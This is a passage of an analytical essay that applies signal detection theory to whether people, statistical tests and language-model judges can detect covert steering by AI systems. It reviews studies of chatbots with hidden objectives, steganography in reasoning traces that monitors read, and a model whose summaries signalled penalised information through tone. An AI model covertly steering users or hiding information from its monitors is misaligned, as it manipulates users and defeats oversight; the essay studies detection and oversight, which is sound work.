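In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, combined the two measurements by testing whether a model could sway business decisions without arousing suspicion. Suspicion is a subjective measure, and calculating a d′ from it would also require ratings of an honest model in the same task.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a later trial of 233 participants by Sabour and colleagues (2025). Chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots weren't told which tactics to use. This is evidence of influence, but showing that the influence went undetected would require the same comparison of suspicion.

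### Knowing what changed your mind

In the studies above, people had to notice an attempt to steer them. People can also be fully aware of a source of advice and still misjudge how much it affected them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with the AI-written summaries of customer reviews on Amazon's product pages.

The 278 participants evaluated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of garbage bags, as if buying them for a friend. They read the product description, then the AI summary and four customer reviews in either order. After each of these three steps, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to create a favourable and an unfavourable version of each.

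On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its direction. The effect was about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.4 when they read it after.

For each product, participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. When the ranking and the measured influence disagreed, participants had usually overrated the reviews. For purchase intentions, they underrated the summary in 27.8% of cases and overrated it in 4.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI summaries without recognising it.

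That may be right, but the helpfulness ranking is indirect evidence, because nobody asked the participants which source had influenced them more. A person can know that a summary changed their mind and still find it less helpful than four detailed reviews.

A general preference for human reviews would also produce this pattern. Someone who always ranks the reviews first will appear to underrate the AI summary whenever the summary had the larger effect, and will never appear to overrate it. This is called response bias in signal detection theory, and some participants clearly had it (one wrote, "I listen to people over AI"). Participants were somewhat sensitive to the summaries' effect, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, but the correlations were only about 0.2. The study doesn't test either threshold for steering, because the summaries were in plain view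 and no one was asked about a hidden purpose.

### When people recognise personalised arguments

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied an influence that people did recognise. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss their ranking with an AI adviser, and then rank the companies again. The researchers had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible.

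The adviser argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of how the participant ranked the options, and presented that ranking as its own judgement. The researchers used each of the six possible rankings equally often. For half the participants, the adviser tied its arguments to personal facts such as their occupation, income or family situation. For the other half, it did not have this information. The recommendation and the evidence were otherwise the same. The researchers also varied whether the adviser matched its conversational style to the participant's personality, but this had no reliable effect on the decisions.

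59.2% of participants changed their ranking with personalised arguments, compared with 35.0% without them. Participants given personalised arguments also moved closer to the adviser's ranking, but they did not rate the adviser as more trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct. A company that monitored only its users' ratings would therefore have missed the change.

Participants noticed the personalisation. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far the advice seemed tailored to them and based on information about them. The average was 5.57 with personal arguments and 3.39 without. This difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 if the ratings in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread. The effect of personalisation on whether people changed their ranking has a d′ of only about 0.6, so this influence was not covert by the standard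 that influence must exceed detection.

People also reported more influence on their decision when the arguments were personal (an average of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 when they were not). Those who changed their rankings after talking to the adviser may have inferred from the change that it had influenced them. Even the lower average was above the middle of the scale. By contrast, most people in the bookselling experiments denied noticing any bias, but the two questions differ, because a person can admit that an adviser influenced them and still believe its advice was impartial.

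The researchers assigned the adviser's ranking in advance and hid this from participants. The reported measures did not test whether participants suspected it. The study also had no group that reconsidered its ranking without an adviser, so it can show how much the personal arguments added, but not how much of the 35% in the other group was due to the AI.

Rahman and colleagues take their results to mean that awareness alone may not protect people's autonomy. The group that received personalised arguments recognised the influence more and also yielded to it more. But this comparison between groups does not show that the individuals who recognised the personalisation were as easily moved as those who missed it.

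### Noticing and resisting

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Werner and colleagues (2024), participants who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the promoted product. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues similarly found that when writing assistants' suggestions favoured one side of a social issue, warning users about the bias did not remove its effect on their attitudes.

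The labelled bookselling chatbot is usually cited as another example, but the labels may have helped somewhat. With a warning and labels, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not significant, but the interval around it runs from a reduction of 15 percentage points to an increase of 4.

The labels' effect on noticing is also hard to measure, because users of the neutral chatbot received no warning, and a warning alone can make people more willing to report bias. Comparing the 39.9% who reported bias with the neutral chatbot's 10.7% would give a d′ of about 1, but that difference could partly reflect the warning's effect on willingness to report. Separating this from better noticing would require a neutral chatbot with the same warning and labels.

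Salvi and colleagues also told everyone afterwards which books were sponsored, and let them reconsider whether to keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead. In the three persuasive groups, the share who kept the book fell by around five percentage points, from about 38%. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it. They may have been unable to free themselves from the influence, or they may just have liked the book. The sponsored books were as good as the rest, so a person who recognised the sales pitch lost little by following it. Choosing the promoted option is therefore not always a failure to resist.

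Some warnings have large effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For one group, the interface labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive it might serve. This group's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw the same kind of conversation without these warnings.

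The explanations may have helped people see how the chatbot was trying to influence them. In interviews about an early version, one participant felt that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A "Sponsored" label shows which product someone is paying to promote, but users must still work out which sentences promote it. This might explain why the labels had so much less effect than the detailed disclosures, but the experiments also differ in other ways. It may be easier to report an unchanged belief than to pass over an appealing book, and people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may feel that they ought to report no change.

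In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, only the dismissable live warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the steered suggestions, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Half of the unprotected participants chose the overpriced hotel, compared with 13% of those with these warnings. Because the warnings changed behaviour without increasing flagging or reported awareness, Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct. This is plausible, but the result supports it less than it seems to, because flagging was a poor measure of what people had noticed.

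The 71.7% also doesn't measure influence, because every participant talked to a steering chatbot and nobody knows how many would have accepted the same suggestions from a neutral one. For example, people accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with a compliment and flagged only 4% of those messages. These figures don't show that flattery was effective, since people might have accepted most of those suggestions without the compliment.

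The evidence that warnings work has a similar gap. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 neutral messages. People who see frequent warnings may become reluctant to accept any suggestion, good or bad, and the reported figures cover only the steered choices. In the *DISARM* experiment, both groups likewise talked to a manipulative chatbot. To show that a warning helps people resist manipulation in particular, researchers would need evidence that people still follow honest advice when the same warning system is running.

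### A hidden source and a hidden influence

Many experiments test whether people can tell AI from humans or AI-made pictures from photographs. They often report d′, as the study of portraits did, because human cases are easy to include for comparison. These experiments measure whether people can identify a source, but someone can know the source of a message without noticing how it influences them.

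The shoppers in the book experiment knew that they were talking to an AI shopping assistant, so their d′ for telling whether it was a person or a program would presumably have been very high. But their d′ for noticing the persuasion was 0.48 at best. Conversely, a person may mistake a chatbot for a human salesman and still recognise every sales tactic it uses, or may talk to an undisclosed bot that has no effect on them.

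Rahman and colleagues note that disclosing AI authorship does not necessarily remove a message's influence. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

Hiding that a program is talking can be objectionable in itself, but disclosing it doesn't reveal what the program is trying to achieve. For example, learning that a purchasing assistant is a program doesn't tell a buyer which supplier it favours. How well people distinguish AI from humans is therefore not evidence of whether they can detect an AI system's steering or whether they are being steered.

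## Can a statistical test or a language model stand in for the human observer?

The bookselling experiments needed about 2,000 participants, and few developers can repeat that for every new model. Many researchers therefore replace the human observer with a statistical test or a language-model judge, which decides whether another model's output is biased, manipulative or wrong.

### A limit on every observer

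One definition of "undetectable" that doesn't depend on a human observer comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside another that looks innocent. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detection as a hypothesis test. An adversary reads a message and must decide whether it comes from the distribution of ordinary messages or the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two distributions, which grows as they diverge. When they are identical, the relative entropy is zero and no adversary can do better than guess.

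A related measure, the total variation distance (TV), translates directly into hit rates and false-alarm rates. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of messages. Any observer, human or machine, flags some set of messages. The hit rate (H) is the probability that a steered message falls into this set, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the probability that a clean one does. Their difference can't exceed the largest difference for any set, so:

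H − F ≤ TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to study how well anyone could tell AI-written text from human text, but the bound holds for any two distributions. If the distance is 0.1, an observer who flags 5% of clean messages can flag at most 15% of steered ones. An observer shown one clean and one steered message can identify the steered one at most about 60% of the time. More training, attention or computing power cannot raise these limits. A relative entropy of 0.02, calculated with natural logarithms, guarantees a distance of at most 0.1.

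The purchasing assistant's strong steering raises the favoured supplier's share from 50% to 60%, so the distance is exactly 0.1 for an auditor who sees only which supplier each buyer chose. An auditor who flags every purchase from the favoured supplier has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which reaches the limit. At stricter cut-offs, the auditor falls short of the limit. For example, to flag only 5% of clean cases, the auditor would have to flag a random tenth of the purchases from the favoured supplier, and would catch 6% of steered cases rather than the 15% the limit allows.

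More evidence helps the observer. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance rises towards 1 as an observer pools independent samples from one source, unless the two distributions are identical. Their example is a social media account, which may have many posts. For the assistant, the distance is 0.1 for one purchase, about 0.26 for ten and 0.69 for a hundred.

The same bound limits influence. Suppose the company keeps complete records of what each user wrote, what the assistant knew about that user and what it replied. The two versions of the assistant can affect purchases only through their replies, so if the distance between the two sets of records is 0.1, the steering can change the supplier's share by at most ten percentage points. Any real influence therefore leaves a difference between the two sets of records and is detectable to an ideal observer, who has complete records and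 knows exactly how often each version would produce them.

The records have to include the information available to the assistant. Otherwise, it could use a private profile of each user to choose its arguments while the overall mix of arguments stayed the same. An auditor who saw only the replies would find no difference, even though users' purchases had changed.

Actual tests are much weaker than an ideal observer, because nobody can calculate the true distance between two distributions of long conversations. Developers can train a classifier to separate them, and its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate gives a lower limit on the distance, subject to sampling error. It never gives an upper limit, because another classifier or a person might find a difference that this one failed to detect.

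Even when a classifier detects an AI system's influence, people may not notice it. The persuasive bookselling chatbot wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books, which a program could detect by counting words, yet most shoppers reported no bias.

### When nobody has a clean sample

Cachin's definition requires a distribution of ordinary messages for comparison. A company that runs a neutral version of its assistant has one, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. If the model has favoured one supplier since its training, a neutral version may not exist.

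*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) describes this problem for reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a task. Developers read these traces for signs of misbehaviour, but a model could in principle hide information in them. To collect a sample of ordinary traces, developers would first have to know which traces hide nothing, which is what they are trying to find out. They can't safely use a sample from another model, because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

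Steering has the same problem, because there is no agreed example of a manipulation-free answer. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) point out in *Unknown Unknowns* that the line between helpful persuasion, suitable personalisation and covert manipulation depends on the user, the subject and the earlier conversation.

Even with labelled examples, a test may learn to detect something other than manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues trained classifiers on manipulative and harmless answers, then tested them on the same kinds of manipulation in new contexts. For several kinds, the classifiers' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped below 0.15. The classifiers also often flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. They had apparently learned to recognise the topics of the manipulative training examples, so they would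 be of little use against an assistant that steers people on a new topic.

### Measuring hidden information by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues avoid the need for a clean sample by comparing how much a message helps different readers. If a message contains hidden information, a receiver who can decode it should benefit more than a trusted agent of similar ability who can't. Researchers give both agents a task, with and without the message, and measure how much the message improves each one's performance. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the trusted agent's. Dividing this gap by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can access.

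Suppose both agents answer 60% of questions correctly without the message. With it, the receiver reaches 80% and the comparison agent 65%. The improvements are 20 and 5 points, so the gap is 15 points and the normalised gap is 15/20, or 0.75. Nobody has to judge whether the message looks suspicious, which is an advantage because hidden content can look normal and strange wording may be a harmless result of training.

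The gap depends on the comparison agent. If a weaker agent rises from 40% to 70% with the same message, it improves by 30 points and the gap is −10. Anwar and colleagues found negative gaps when they used a smaller model for comparison, because it gained more than the receiver from the parts of the message that anyone could read. A stronger comparison agent may work out the hidden content, which shrinks the gap. In the experiments, the gap also shrank when the comparison models had more time to reason.

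The gap also depends on the task. For one set of messages, it was close to zero when the agents had to answer the original question, but large when they had to tell whether the model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested. So a gap of zero means only that the receiver had no advantage over this comparison agent on this task.

In practice, the method also requires that researchers can intercept the message, show it to both agents, observe their responses without causing irreversible effects, and see the effects within the test period. Reasoning traces usually meet these conditions, but conversations with people often don't, because nobody can replay a conversation to a buyer who has already had it, and a change of belief may not affect decisions until months later.

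A more basic limitation is that most steering of people doesn't depend on a secret that only one reader can decode. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from its own summaries. The decisions in the training data depended on nationality, but the researchers penalised the model for mentioning it. The summaries came to signal the decision through their tone. An untrained model predicted the decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained one did (88%), so there was no positive gap.

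That is the right result for a measure of secret communication, because any capable reader could pick up the tone. But the tone could still sway a loan officer who didn't notice it. Likewise, the purchasing assistant may influence buyers covertly even if a comparison model would understand everything it writes. The gap can help developers check whether a model is hiding information from its monitor, but it can't replace a test of whether people notice how a text affects them.

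### Judges checking errors in plain view

A developer can give a language-model judge a conversation and ask for a verdict, without a clean sample or a second agent. But the judge's sensitivity and criterion may differ greatly from a person's.

*Beyond Accuracy* measured both for five models on 19 tasks, with 4,551 usable judgments. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had set several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. The judges also saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed the error.

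The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant appeared to have checked its recommendation. Some versions described no checks, while the most elaborate went through every requirement and added that the assistant had re-examined the crucial one. Confident accounts did not lead the judges to approve bad recommendations. Across the five models, judges rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the faulty recommendations, and in 98% of these cases they named the requirement that the restaurant actually failed.

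Instead, the accounts made some judges reject good recommendations. When the review excerpts didn't name the restaurant, the false-alarm rate of the most susceptible model, Qwen3-Next-80B, rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Across all five judges, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They had become more suspicious (c went from −0.9 to −1.6) but no less able to recognise errors (d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7).

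The finding about d′ is less precise than it looks. When a judge catches almost every error, d′ depends heavily on a few misses and on the correction for extreme rates, so a moderate change in sensitivity would be hard to detect. The rise in false alarms doesn't depend on that correction.

In the version without labels, judges explained about 60% of their wrongful rejections by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated this explanation and, with the most elaborate account, reduced Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. False alarms still rose with more elaborate accounts, partly because some judges treated any requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant had failed. Qwen's stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly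 accepted one (94.9).

The near-perfect hit rates apply only to errors the judge can check against the evidence it has. A biased recommendation may break no requirement. If two suppliers are equally good and the assistant always praises the same one, no review will expose the steering. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have caught the same errors or raised as many false alarms.

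### Judges that don't know what to look for

*Unknown Unknowns* comes closer to the problem of covert steering. Srivastav and colleagues defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including disguised product promotion, false claims of expertise, invented consensus, emotional pressure and deliberate vagueness. They set up two small models to answer with and without each one, and generated answers to 4,000 prompts. Half of the answers were manipulative, and each of these was a single reply with an open and fairly obvious example of one tactic.

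In one of the two main conditions, the judges' prompt described the tactic to look for. In the other, it asked only whether the answer contained any hidden intention, as an auditor would have to ask about a new system. The d′ and c values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the judges' average error rates.

| Judge | Prompt | Clean answers flagged | Manipulative answers missed | d′ | c |
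|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Tactic described | 10% | 12% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 19% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tactic described | 11% | 18% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 10% | 27% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| o3 | Tactic described | 10% | 22% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| o3 | General | 3% | 52% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Tactic described | 15% | 7% | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General | 66% | 2% | 1.6 | −1.2 |

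With the general prompt, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two thirds of the clean ones. Srivastav and colleagues describe these as opposite weaknesses, but by d′ the two models were about equally good at telling manipulative answers from clean ones. They differed mainly in how much evidence they required before flagging an answer, which a developer might be able to adjust with a different prompt or a rating scale. Researchers who used only one of the models could therefore conclude that most of the manipulation was undetectable (with o3) or that almost none of it was (with Claude Opus 4).

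The same calculation qualifies the finding that more capable models don't help. With the general prompt, GPT-5.4 had a lower F1 than the older GPT-4.1 because it missed more manipulative answers, but it also flagged about half as many clean answers and had a slightly higher d′. When the prompt described the tactic, GPT-5.4 did worse on both F1 and d′. These results show neither a consistent improvement nor a clear decline. Most of the judges in the study date from 2025, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

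Srivastav and colleagues also gave three judges the definitions of all ten tactics at once. This raised F1 compared with the general prompt, and they describe the change as an improvement in detection. All three judges missed fewer manipulative answers but flagged more clean ones. Only GPT-4.1 got better at telling the two apart, with d′ rising from about 1.7 to 1.9. For GPT-5.4, d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.7, and for o3 it fell from 1.8 to 1.6.

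Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since an answer with one intended tactic could contain another by accident. The high miss rates are harder to explain away. The researchers read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to classify a manipulative answer as harmless. Real steering would probably be subtler and spread over several turns. It is presumably also much rarer than in this test, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

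The study does not show how these judges compare with ordinary readers. A judge could miss half the manipulative answers and still do better than most users. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, checked the labels on a tenth of the data, but they knew what kinds of manipulation to expect.

### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

A judge that recognises manipulative language might still judge influence poorly. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday matter, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. Some chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and others had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

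The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation with prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no statistically significant correlation with the size of the change in belief (correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.04). Only the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, was correlated with it (0.137).

This result rules out using the detectors' scores as a substitute for measuring what happened to people. A company could train its assistant until a detector found no manipulative language, without knowing whether the assistant had become any less influential. The detectors may still have recognised manipulation. If honest and manipulative conversations changed beliefs by similar amounts, a detector that labelled every conversation correctly would still have a near-zero correlation with belief change. The size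 of one person's change also doesn't measure influence without a comparison group.

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than the detectors'. But the models' predictions for individuals were still far off. Their typical error (the root mean square) was 20 to 22 points, while predicting the average change for every participant would have given an error of about 22. Models this accurate might help rank conversations for review, but they can't establish how much any one conversation influenced a person.

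### What a judge must show before it replaces people

In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues define covert influence as undetectable by humans but use language-model judges to filter out detectable cases. Replacing human observers with a model judge requires evidence that the judge detects what people notice.

Researchers who label data have developed tests for a similar decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that the usual scores can't settle it, because whether an F1 of 0.6 is good enough depends on how well a person would do. They compare the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items. They leave out one person at a time and check whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it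 meets this standard for at least half of the people.

Their method works best when the same people label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement of 0.40 may rise to 0.44, which lowers agreement to 0.56. The test must also rule out a larger fall with 95% confidence.

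Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Results depended mainly on the task, so a judge's success at grading summaries is not evidence that it can replace people at spotting steering. About 100 items were often enough, but the test means little when people hardly agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

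These tests suit tasks in which human judgement defines the right answer. In studies of covert steering, however, the experimenter knows which conversations were steered, and people may agree with each other because they all missed the steering. The evidence needed to validate a judge therefore depends on what the judge is used for.

An automated judge that replaces a human reviewer should catch at least as much steering at the same false-alarm rate. But if the judge is used to estimate what people would notice, it must make the same mistakes they do. The best vision-language models recognise AI-made portraits better than young adults do, so they are useful detectors but bad evidence of what people can see. If a judge catches 90% of steered conversations and users catch 20%, its verdicts will make the steering look far more noticeable to users than it is.

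Matching people's overall rates isn't enough for this second job. Suppose that users and a judge each flag 20% of steered conversations, but for unrelated reasons. Only 4% of the conversations will be flagged by both. The judge will pass four fifths of the conversations that users flagged, even though it flags the same share overall. Researchers therefore have to compare the judge's answers with the users' answers conversation by conversation.

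Language-model judges sometimes agree poorly with people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), both rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for how guarded the model was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was, even though the samples were chosen to cover a wide range. Agreement was much better when the ratings were averaged for each model. A judge might therefore identify which of several assistants people find most deferential, but not which conversations gave them that impression.

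The human data must also come from the people and situation the claim is about. In the experiment with scripted dark patterns, two prepared researchers recognised most of the manipulative messages, but participants rarely flagged them. A judge's perfect agreement with the researchers would therefore be almost no evidence of what users notice.

When a developer uses a judge to filter messages, the most important human test is on the messages that pass. The filter keeps the steered messages that the judge fails to detect, so the judge may agree with people much less on the messages that pass than it does on average. The developer should mix the steered messages that pass with clean ones, have people try to tell them apart, and report an upper bound on the participants' d′. The developer should repeat this test after any update to the judge or to the model it checks.

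A judge that passes a test against a pool of annotators may still not match every group within it. Omar and colleagues note that their test compares the model with a typical member of the whole pool, and they recommend separate tests for groups whose views matter. If experienced reviewers notice tactics that most users miss, a judge could pass on the pooled labels and still be a poor substitute for those reviewers.

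## How much do overseers differ, and what does training change?

People differ in how well they can detect an AI system's steering. Few researchers have measured how much, but psychologists have studied the same question for lies and, more recently, for AI-written text. People judging whether someone is lying differ mainly in how suspicious they are. Some people do little better than guess at identifying AI-written text, while others are almost always right.

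### Lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged about 48% of the lies and 39% of the true statements to be lies. The mean d′ was 0.24.

The groups that caught more lies also disbelieved more true statements. Bond and DePaulo conclude that results vary between studies largely because people differ in how readily they call something a lie, and much less because they differ in ability. Their second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), compared individuals across 247 samples. After correction for measurement error, the standard deviation in people's ability to detect lies was under one percentage point. People differed more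 in how inclined they were to believe what they heard.

Professional experience made little difference to accuracy. In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies, and people without such experience, judged the same statements. The professionals' accuracy was 0.03 standard deviations lower, with a 95% interval from 0.11 lower to 0.06 higher. Across the whole literature, professionals believed slightly fewer statements (52% compared with 56%), but that comparison involves different statements and situations.

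In five studies, people who talked with a speaker judged that speaker more truthful than onlookers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In ten comparisons, conversation partners and onlookers did not differ significantly in how well they told lies from truths. An employee who both uses and oversees the purchasing assistant may likewise trust it more readily than a colleague who only reads the transcripts.

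A few people may still be exceptional. Gary Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise*, identified two correctional officers who were over 80% accurate on a first assessment. One high score is weak evidence of skill, because a typical study in the 2006 meta-analysis had 41 people judge 16 statements each. If everyone had a true accuracy of 54%, about one person per study would get at least 13 right (81%) by luck. Researchers therefore have to test apparent experts again, as Bond did.

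These results may not carry over to AI steering. The typical statement in the meta-analysis lasted 52 seconds, whereas a reviewer can reread a long transcript and compare it with others. An assistant can also steer people without lying, by using only true statements.

### AI-written text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found much larger differences in ability. They hired people to read articles and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. Every human article came from an established American publication and had an AI-written counterpart with the same title and subtitle. Each test set contained 30 human and 30 AI-written articles.

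In the first set, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four readers who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones (d′ of about 0.1). Five readers who often used them for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). The experienced readers had no training in detection and got no feedback during the study. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale against the experienced group's 4.4, so an employer could not have found the good detectors by asking people how sure they were.

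Nine people are too few to show how common this ability is, but luck is an unlikely explanation. Russell and colleagues noticed one reader with a nearly perfect score, recruited four more with similar backgrounds, and found that all four did about as well.

Feedback may explain why experience helped here but not with lies. People who edit a chatbot's drafts know that the chatbot wrote them, so they see many correctly labelled examples. Police officers often never learn whether a witness lied. Reviewers of the purchasing assistant are probably more like the police officers, unless their employer shows them transcripts it knows to be steered or clean.

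The five experienced readers then judged four more sets, bringing each reader's total to 150 AI articles and 150 human ones. The d′ and c values below are calculated from their overall rates.

| Reader | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 3.5 | −0.2 |
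| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 3.7 | 0.4 |

Readers 2 and 3 look about equally sensitive, although reader 3 missed more than three times as many AI articles. Reader 3's total combines very different results, with at least 87% of the AI articles caught in each of the first three sets but only 5 of 30 in the fourth, when a newer model, o1-Pro, wrote them. With the log-linear correction, the fourth set gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 1.5, similar to reviewer A's in the earlier example.

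For the last set, the researchers gave o1-Pro a guide to the clues the readers had been using and told it to avoid them. Reader 3 flagged none of the 30 o1-Pro articles as AI-written and one of the 30 human ones, which is no evidence that the reader could tell them apart. This reader had been treating contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Reader 4 made no mistakes on the same 60 articles.

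### Variation within one person

An overseer's performance also changes from hour to hour. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Sterz and colleagues make self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention, one of their conditions for effective oversight. They give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight becomes ineffective, however well the person understands the vehicles. Sterz and colleagues give no figures for how quickly attention lapses.

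Lapses of attention can affect both sensitivity and the criterion. Suppose reviewer B, who normally flags 73% of steered transcripts and 27% of clean ones, starts passing a fifth of all transcripts unread. The rates fall to 58% and 22%, so d′ drops from 1.23 to 1.00 and c rises from 0 to 0.29. The company might conclude that B had become both less able and more reluctant to flag, even though B still judges the transcripts B reads exactly as before. Shorter shifts might help, but more careful instructions about what counts as steering would not.

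Readiness to flag can also depend on what a case is about. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates three influences on whether people believe false information: their ability to tell true from false, their general threshold for accepting a claim, and a tendency to accept claims that fit their own views. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who already likes the favoured supplier may need stronger evidence before flagging praise of it. A single c would average that reviewer's thresholds across suppliers they like and suppliers they don't.

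### Why pooled figures mislead

Researchers often pool everyone's answers and calculate one d′ for the group. If the group is two reviewers, A and B, who read the same number of transcripts, the resulting d′ is wrong in a predictable way.

| | Steered flagged | Clean flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20% | 2% | 1.21 |
| Reviewer B | 73% | 27% | 1.23 |
| Both pooled | 46.5% | 14.5% | 0.97 |

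The pooled d′ is about a fifth lower than either reviewer's own because pooling treats the difference between their criteria as extra noise in the evidence. The pooled value implies that they would pick the steered transcript from a pair 75% of the time, but each would do so about 80% of the time.

The size of the error is easy to work out when reviewers have the same d′ and their criteria are normally distributed around an average, with a standard deviation of σ. An individual's evidence has a standard deviation of 1. For a randomly chosen reviewer, what matters is whether the evidence exceeds that reviewer's criterion, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The pooled rates therefore give:

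pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

If σ is 0.5, pooling makes the reviewers' sensitivity look about a tenth lower than it is, and if σ is 1, almost 30% lower. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ from the average rates of each group of judges, so their 0.24 may be somewhat too low. Even if σ were 1, the corrected figure would be only 0.34, so people would still be poor at detecting lies.

Pooling causes a different problem when people differ in ability. Adding up all nine readers' answers to the first set of AI articles gives a hit rate of 77%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and a d′ of about 1.4. But four readers had a d′ close to 0 and five had one around 3, so the pooled figure describes none of them. A developer who reported it would make the articles seem moderately hard for everyone to detect, when they were nearly impossible for some readers and easy for others.

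Changes within one person have the same effect. A reviewer who flags like B in the morning and like A in the afternoon has a d′ of about 1.2 all day, but calculating it from the day's totals gives 0.97. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ and c separately for each reviewer, and for different parts of a shift with enough answers, and report how widely they vary. If each reviewer has judged only a few cases, a hierarchical model can help because it estimates each reviewer's values and the spread across the group together.

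### Whose ability should count?

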